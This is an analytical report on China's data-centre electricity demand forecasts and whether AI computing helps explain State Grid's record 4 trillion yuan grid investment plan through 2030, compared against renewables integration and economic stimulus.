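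Zhao and colleagues report that some Chinese centres reach 80% utilisation immediately, while others stay at 10% to 20% for years. This idle capacity is a reason to discount announced capacity, but it also means that consumption can rise without any construction. If the 32 GW that China had at the end of 2025 ran at an average of 70% of capacity, it would use about 196 TWh a year, some 72 TWh more than Rystad's estimate for 2025. Those 72 TWh are only about a ninth of the increase the NEA expects.

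Efficiency is the hardest of these factors to forecast. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and answering all the world's conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 4 TWh a year. These figures alone would make 800 TWh look far too high, but people are also moving to video generation, long chains of reasoning and AI agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% worldwide in 2025 even with the efficiency gains. The high forecasters are right that efficiency has not stopped growth so far, but they still need to show that demand for these heavier uses will outgrow efficiency gains by a wide margin for five more years.

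### Consumption in 2026

Metered data for 2026 are evidence that the IEA's forecast is too low. Internet data services used 79.3 TWh in the first nine months, 41.6% more than a year earlier, according to the National Energy Administration's *2026年1-9月全社会用电量同比增长3.9%* (2026). They used another 9.9 TWh in October, according to Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026). Their use over the ten months was therefore about 26 TWh higher than a year earlier. On the IEA's path, all Chinese data centres would add only about 22 TWh in the whole of 2026.

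Despite this, the IEA's forecast could still be right if companies are closing their own server rooms and renting space or cloud services instead. Their electricity use would then move into the internet data services category without adding to the national total. Data from southern China suggest that something like this may be happening. In China Southern Power Grid's territory, internet data services used 55.1% more electricity in the first three quarters, but the several hundred data centres that the company monitors used only 26.8% more, Xinhua reported in October. Even 26.8% is well above 18%, and it may be an underestimate, since the monitored group could exclude newly opened sites.

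The same data support the NEA's forecast less than the headline growth rates appear to. Growth in electricity use by internet data services slowed from 44% in the first half of the year to 35.4% in September and 34.7% in October. In both periods, monthly use was about 2.5 TWh higher than a year earlier. Consumption is rising quickly, but the yearly increase is not yet getting larger, as it would have to for computing centres' use to grow 36% a year until 2030. A few months of data do not rule out a later acceleration, especially if the memory shortage ends in 2027. If use by all computing centres grew from the NEA's figure of 170 TWh at 26.8% a year, the rate for the monitored southern centres, it would reach about 560 TWh in 2030, twice the IEA's forecast and 30% less than the NEA's.

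## State Grid's record investment and the part data centres play

State Grid announced its plan to invest 4 trillion yuan on 15 January 2026. The NEA first presented its forecast of 800 TWh for computing centres that May and repeated it in October. By then, State Grid's investment had been setting records for years, according to Guo in *China’s State Grid to Invest Record USD574 Billion Over Next Five Years*. The official forecast therefore cannot have started the rise in spending, although State Grid may have expected heavy demand from AI before the NEA published a number.

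### Spending from 2023 to 2026

State Grid's headline investment figures cover all its fixed assets, including pumped-storage plants. The China Electricity Council publishes a figure that covers only grid projects, but for the whole country. In 2025 State Grid spent over 650 billion yuan on fixed assets, more than the 639.5 billion that the whole country spent on grid projects, according to gmt8press' *In 2025, China's investment in power grid construction projects increased by 5.1%* (2026). The gap between fixed-asset and grid investment is smaller in some provinces. State Grid's Zhejiang subsidiary, for example, put 90% of its fixed-asset investment into the grid in the first half of 2026, according to sxcoal's *Zhejiang grid fixed-asset investment hits record high in H1* (2026).

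| Year | State Grid, all fixed assets (billion yuan) | Several grid companies, all fixed assets (billion yuan) | Grid projects nationwide (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | over 500 spent | – | – |
| 2024 | roughly 600 spent (estimate) | 782 spent by State Grid and China Southern | about 608 spent |
| 2025 | over 650 spent | over 825 planned by State Grid and China Southern | 639.5 spent |
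| 2026 | over 310 spent by June | over 600 spent by September, about 900 expected for the year, by all grid companies | 459.4 spent by September |

The joint figures for 2024 and 2025 come from a brokerage report, *2026年电网设备行业景气有望持续提升* (2025). Subtracting State Grid's 650 billion from the 2025 plan leaves about 175 billion for China Southern. If China Southern spent a similar amount in 2024, State Grid spent roughly 600 billion that year.

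State Grid does not appear to have published a target for 2026 alone, but two rough calculations give similar estimates. According to Xinhua, the NEA said at the end of October that grid companies had spent over 600 billion yuan by September, two-thirds of what they expected to spend in the year. That implies about 900 billion for 2026. China Southern has budgeted 180 billion, according to *Grid upgrade to power tech prowess* (Zheng, 2026), which leaves about 720 billion for State Grid and the small independent grids. Alternatively, if State Grid keeps up the 12.6% growth that Xinhua reported for the first half, it will spend about 732 billion.

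Both estimates are below the 800 billion a year that the five-year plan requires on average, a figure Reuters' *China grid investment to hit record $574 bn* (2026) also gives. Growth of 7% a year from 650 billion would bring the five-year total to 4 trillion, with about 696 billion in 2026 and 912 billion in 2030. Both estimates for 2026 are slightly above that path, so the company is not behind schedule.

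Nearly all of the 12.6% growth came in the first quarter. State Grid invested nearly 130 billion yuan in those three months, about 37% more than a year earlier, according to Lin's *China’s Power Grid Investment Hits USD24.5 Billion in First Quarter* (2026). Subtracting the first quarter from the half-year totals leaves about 180 billion yuan for the second quarter in both 2025 and 2026. Grid-project investment nationwide fell about 15% in the second quarter, then rose 6.8% in the third, according to Council figures in Yicai's *前三季度全国电力消费单出炉* (2026).

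The advertised 40% increase also looks larger than it is, because it is relative to the 2021–2025 average of about 570 billion yuan a year. The new average is 23% higher than spending in 2025 alone. State Grid may well spend more than it has announced. In 2021 it planned to invest $350 billion over five years, according to the IEA's *14th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development*, or about 2.3 trillion yuan at that year's exchange rate. It spent about 2.86 trillion, though the earlier plan may have covered only the grid.

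### What the money buys

State Grid says it is raising investment because its network cannot absorb enough renewable power or move enough of it between regions. In Tibet, Gansu and Qinghai, more than 10% of potential wind and solar output went to waste in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Guo.

State Grid wants to raise its capacity to move power between provinces and regions by more than 30% by 2030. It had 377 GW at the end of 2025, according to its social responsibility report, so the goal is about 490 GW. The government's national power-system plan has a narrower target of raising west-to-east capacity from 340 GW to more than 420 GW. It also aims to increase the power neighbouring provinces can lend each other from 80 to 120 GW. China expects to open 15 more ultra-high-voltage direct-current lines by 2030, according to People's Daily Online's *China's investment in new-type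 power grids expected to exceed 5 trillion yuan* (2026).

State Grid spent 260.4 billion yuan on local networks in 2025, about 40% of its fixed-asset investment, and 56.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about 44%. Much of this work is to handle rooftop solar panels and car chargers, which connect to these networks. The government wants local networks to be able to accommodate 900 GW of small-scale renewable capacity in 2030, up from 500 GW in 2025. It also wants the number of charging points to double to more than 40 million.

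Pumped-storage plants pump water uphill when power is plentiful and release it through turbines when power is scarce. State Grid had 45 GW of them in operation at the end of 2025. Including plants approved or under construction, the total is over 95 GW, according to Science and Technology Daily's *扩投资稳增长 国家电网上半年固定资产投资超3100亿元* (2026). The national target for 2030 is about 160 GW in operation.

State Grid also plans to connect about 200 GW of wind and solar capacity a year, according to *State Grid plans massive investments for 15th Five-Year Plan* (Zheng, 2026). That is well below the 330 GW it connected in 2025, even though the company plans to spend more each year. The most likely explanation is that the network fell behind during the boom in solar construction and much of the money is for catching up. Building the connections themselves took only a little over 10 billion yuan in the first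 quarter, about 8% of State Grid's investment.

### Renewables, stimulus or AI?

State Grid's stated priorities for its 4 trillion yuan investment emphasise renewables and do not mention data centres. The priorities, published in February 2026 and reported in CCTV's *利好!4万亿元,投资方向确定了!* (2026), put the green transition first, followed by a stronger grid and new technology. Electrification is another reason to invest in the grid. The government wants electricity to supply 35% of final energy use in 2030, up from 30%, and services and households together accounted for half of the growth in electricity use in 2025, according to China Information News (2026).

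Officials openly acknowledge that economic stimulus is another motive. China's fixed-asset investment fell 8.1% in the first ten months of 2026, and infrastructure investment fell 5.1%, according to Xinhua's *China's fixed-asset investment down 8.1 pct in first 10 months* (2026). Investment in electricity supply rose 9.9% over the same period, People's Daily Online's *“六张网”投资发力* (2026) reported. Science and Technology Daily presented State Grid's half-year spending as carrying out the leadership's decision to expand investment and stabilise growth. A state company can spend more when private developers are cutting back, and its spending creates orders for steel, copper and transformers.

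The argument that AI is helping to drive grid investment starts with the companies' plans. Lin reports that State Grid and China Southern intend to concentrate on four areas, including coordination between power grids and computing infrastructure. In April 2026 the Communist Party's Politburo called for faster construction of six kinds of network, including power grids and computing. In a section of its power-system plan on developing electricity and computing together, the government also promises computing centres a highly reliable supply. Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, told Zheng that both the green transition and the AI boom depend on a massive grid upgrade.

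AI may also affect local networks more than one would expect from national totals. Peng Chengyao of S&P Global told a Beijing forum that companies could train models in remote regions, but that inference, the everyday running of trained models, needs to be near users. The load from inference is also harder to predict, so she expects it to strain city grids, according to Yicai's *2030年数据中心耗电将超日本全年，电网如何不“被掏空”？* (2026).

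These motives are compatible, since a new substation can connect a solar farm, supply a data centre and contribute to the government's growth target. But the evidence for renewables and stimulus is more specific than the evidence for data centres. State Grid has tied its plan to numerical targets for wind, solar and transmission, while its statements about computing include no figures for spending or capacity.

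### Computing's share of demand growth

Neither State Grid nor the government appears to have published a breakdown of the 4 trillion yuan by cause. Demand growth is a rough substitute, and the NEA expects it to average about 600 TWh a year until 2030.

| Forecast for computing | Added use per year | Share of 600 TWh | Same share of 4 trillion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEA | 126 TWh | 21% | 840 billion |
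| S&P Global, in Yicai: 3% to 5% of national use in 2030 | 46 to 99 TWh | 8% to 17% | 310 to 660 billion |
| CAICT, main forecast | 61 TWh | 10% | 400 billion |
| IEA, April 2025 | 32 TWh | 5% | 210 billion |

The last column is only illustrative, because a share of demand growth is not the same as a share of spending. State Grid would need to spend some of the money even if demand stopped growing. In 2025, for example, it worked on 170 projects to protect lines in the northeast from ice and other disasters, and on 90 to strengthen county grids. Old housing estates also need new wiring, and coastal lines need protection from typhoons.

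Grid companies also have to build for the busiest hour of the year, and data centres add less to that peak than their annual consumption suggests. In February the Council forecast consumption of about 10,950 TWh in 2026, which is an average load of 1,250 GW, and a peak of around 1,600 GW. If peak and average load keep that ratio, 3,000 TWh of extra annual demand by 2030 will raise the peak by about 440 GW. Computing centres run day and night, so their extra 630 TWh in the NEA's forecast would add about 72 GW. That is 16% of the increase in the peak, compared with 21% of the increase in annual demand. Air conditioning adds more to the peak than its annual consumption suggests, because it uses most of its power in a few hot weeks.

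A data centre's local substation has to handle the centre's full rated load, even if the centre normally draws half as much. State Grid could therefore spend heavily on connecting centres that use little electricity.

The grid investment a data centre needs also depends on how far it is from its power source. A data centre beside a wind farm in Gansu needs only a short line, while one in Hangzhou that runs on Gansu's wind power needs a line of well over a thousand kilometres. That line also supplies homes and factories, so how much of its cost is attributed to AI, renewables or other customers depends on the accounting method.

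Even on the highest estimate in the table, data centres account for only 840 billion yuan of the plan. Without them, State Grid would still invest 3.16 trillion yuan, more than in any earlier five-year period. Data centres could account for a larger share of the increase over the previous five years, which is about 1.14 trillion yuan. By the same crude method, they could explain nearly three-quarters of that increase if the NEA is right, but less than a fifth if the IEA is. The true share is probably well below three-quarters, because State Grid has to catch up with years of solar construction anyway.

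### What could reduce the need for new lines

It would be very hard to meet the demand in the official forecast by sending western power to eastern data centres. The ultra-high-voltage line from Ningxia to Hunan can carry 8 GW and should deliver 36 TWh a year, according to State Grid's social responsibility report. At that rate, the 15 lines due by 2030 would deliver 540 TWh a year, less than the 630 TWh that the NEA expects computing to add, and those lines must also supply many other customers. Computing-power coordination is partly a response to this problem.

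Building data centres in the west would reduce the need for long-distance lines. The government's broader energy plan, *新型能源体系建设“十五五”规划* (2026), calls for computing hubs to be located near large renewable bases and for eastern regions to meet 70% of the growth in their energy use from their own production. The western city of Ulanqab had 220 exaflops of computing capacity in mid-November, 85% more than a year earlier, People's Daily Online reported. But China's AI computing capacity grew 146% in the year to September, so Ulanqab seems to be losing share. If inference keeps moving towards users, as Peng expects, siting policy will relieve the long-distance lines more than the city networks.

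Direct green-power supply uses a dedicated line to connect a wind or solar plant to a nearby customer. By the end of September 2026, 24 provinces had issued rules for it, but local authorities had approved only 12 projects for computing centres, according to Xinhua. A centre that relies on the public grid on windless nights still needs a connection to it, so direct supply may save more on long-distance lines than on local ones.

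Data centres can also use less power when the grid is under strain. In July 2026 State Grid's Shanghai subsidiary ran a trial with 16 operators, including Alibaba and China Telecom's Shanghai branch. *Shanghai’s computing-grid coordination marks a national first* (Li, 2026) reports that the operators cut their draw on the grid by 97.8 MW within two hours, the largest such reduction in any Chinese city so far. They lowered their equipment's power use, moved computing tasks to other regions and switched to backup diesel generators when necessary.

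The trial was a technical success, but it was small. The government wants customers nationwide to be able to cut peak demand by more than 100 GW in 2030, about a thousand times the trial's reduction. Li does not say how much of that reduction came from diesel generators, which relieve the grid but save no energy and pollute. Moving computing tasks to another region helps only if that region has spare power. Still, if computing centres had an average load of 91 GW in 2030, as the NEA's forecast implies, and could cut a tenth of it at peak times, they would free about 9 GW, slightly more than the capacity of the Ningxia–Hunan line.

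### Overbuilding and local shortages

State Grid could easily build too much. An official in its development department told CCTV that he expected national electricity demand to grow about 5.5% a year until 2030. Demand grew only 3.9% in the first nine months of 2026 and 1.6% in the third quarter, when a cool summer in the east and centre reduced household use. State Grid's policy is also to build moderately ahead of demand. In *城乡电网建设提速背景下民生用电服务的协同提升*, written for the credit-rating agency Dagong, Zhang Jinjing and Zhang Aofu (2026) warn that urban and rural grid construction may increase debt and strain cash flow in the short term. They argue that the main question is now whether there are workable arrangements for recovering the cost and maintaining what grid companies build, rather than whether the companies invest enough.

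If forecasts of data-centre demand prove too high, the main lines would probably not sit idle for long. The NEA's and the IEA's forecasts for 2030 differ by about 520 TWh. National demand grows by that much in about 10 months at the rate the NEA expects, or in about 14 months at the slower rate of 2026. Slower growth in total demand is a bigger risk. If it grows 4.25% a year instead of 5.5%, China will use almost 800 TWh less in 2030 than State Grid's official expects, although data centres could account for part of that shortfall. A substation built for a computing park that never fills is more likely to go to waste than the main lines, because it may have no other customers nearby.

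Shortages are also likely to be local. The Council expects supply and demand to balance nationally this winter, but warns that some areas could run short at peak hours in a severe cold spell or if fuel is scarce. Demand rose 5.6% in western China in the first nine months and only 0.9% in the centre, so one region can have spare capacity while another has a bottleneck. A data centre can be built in one or two years, but a new substation takes three to five, so a grid company that waits until demand is certain will connect some centres late.

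Building somewhat early seems less risky than waiting in the large cities and computing hubs, particularly where a substation could serve other customers. The case for building early is much weaker where signed data-centre contracts are the only evidence of future demand.
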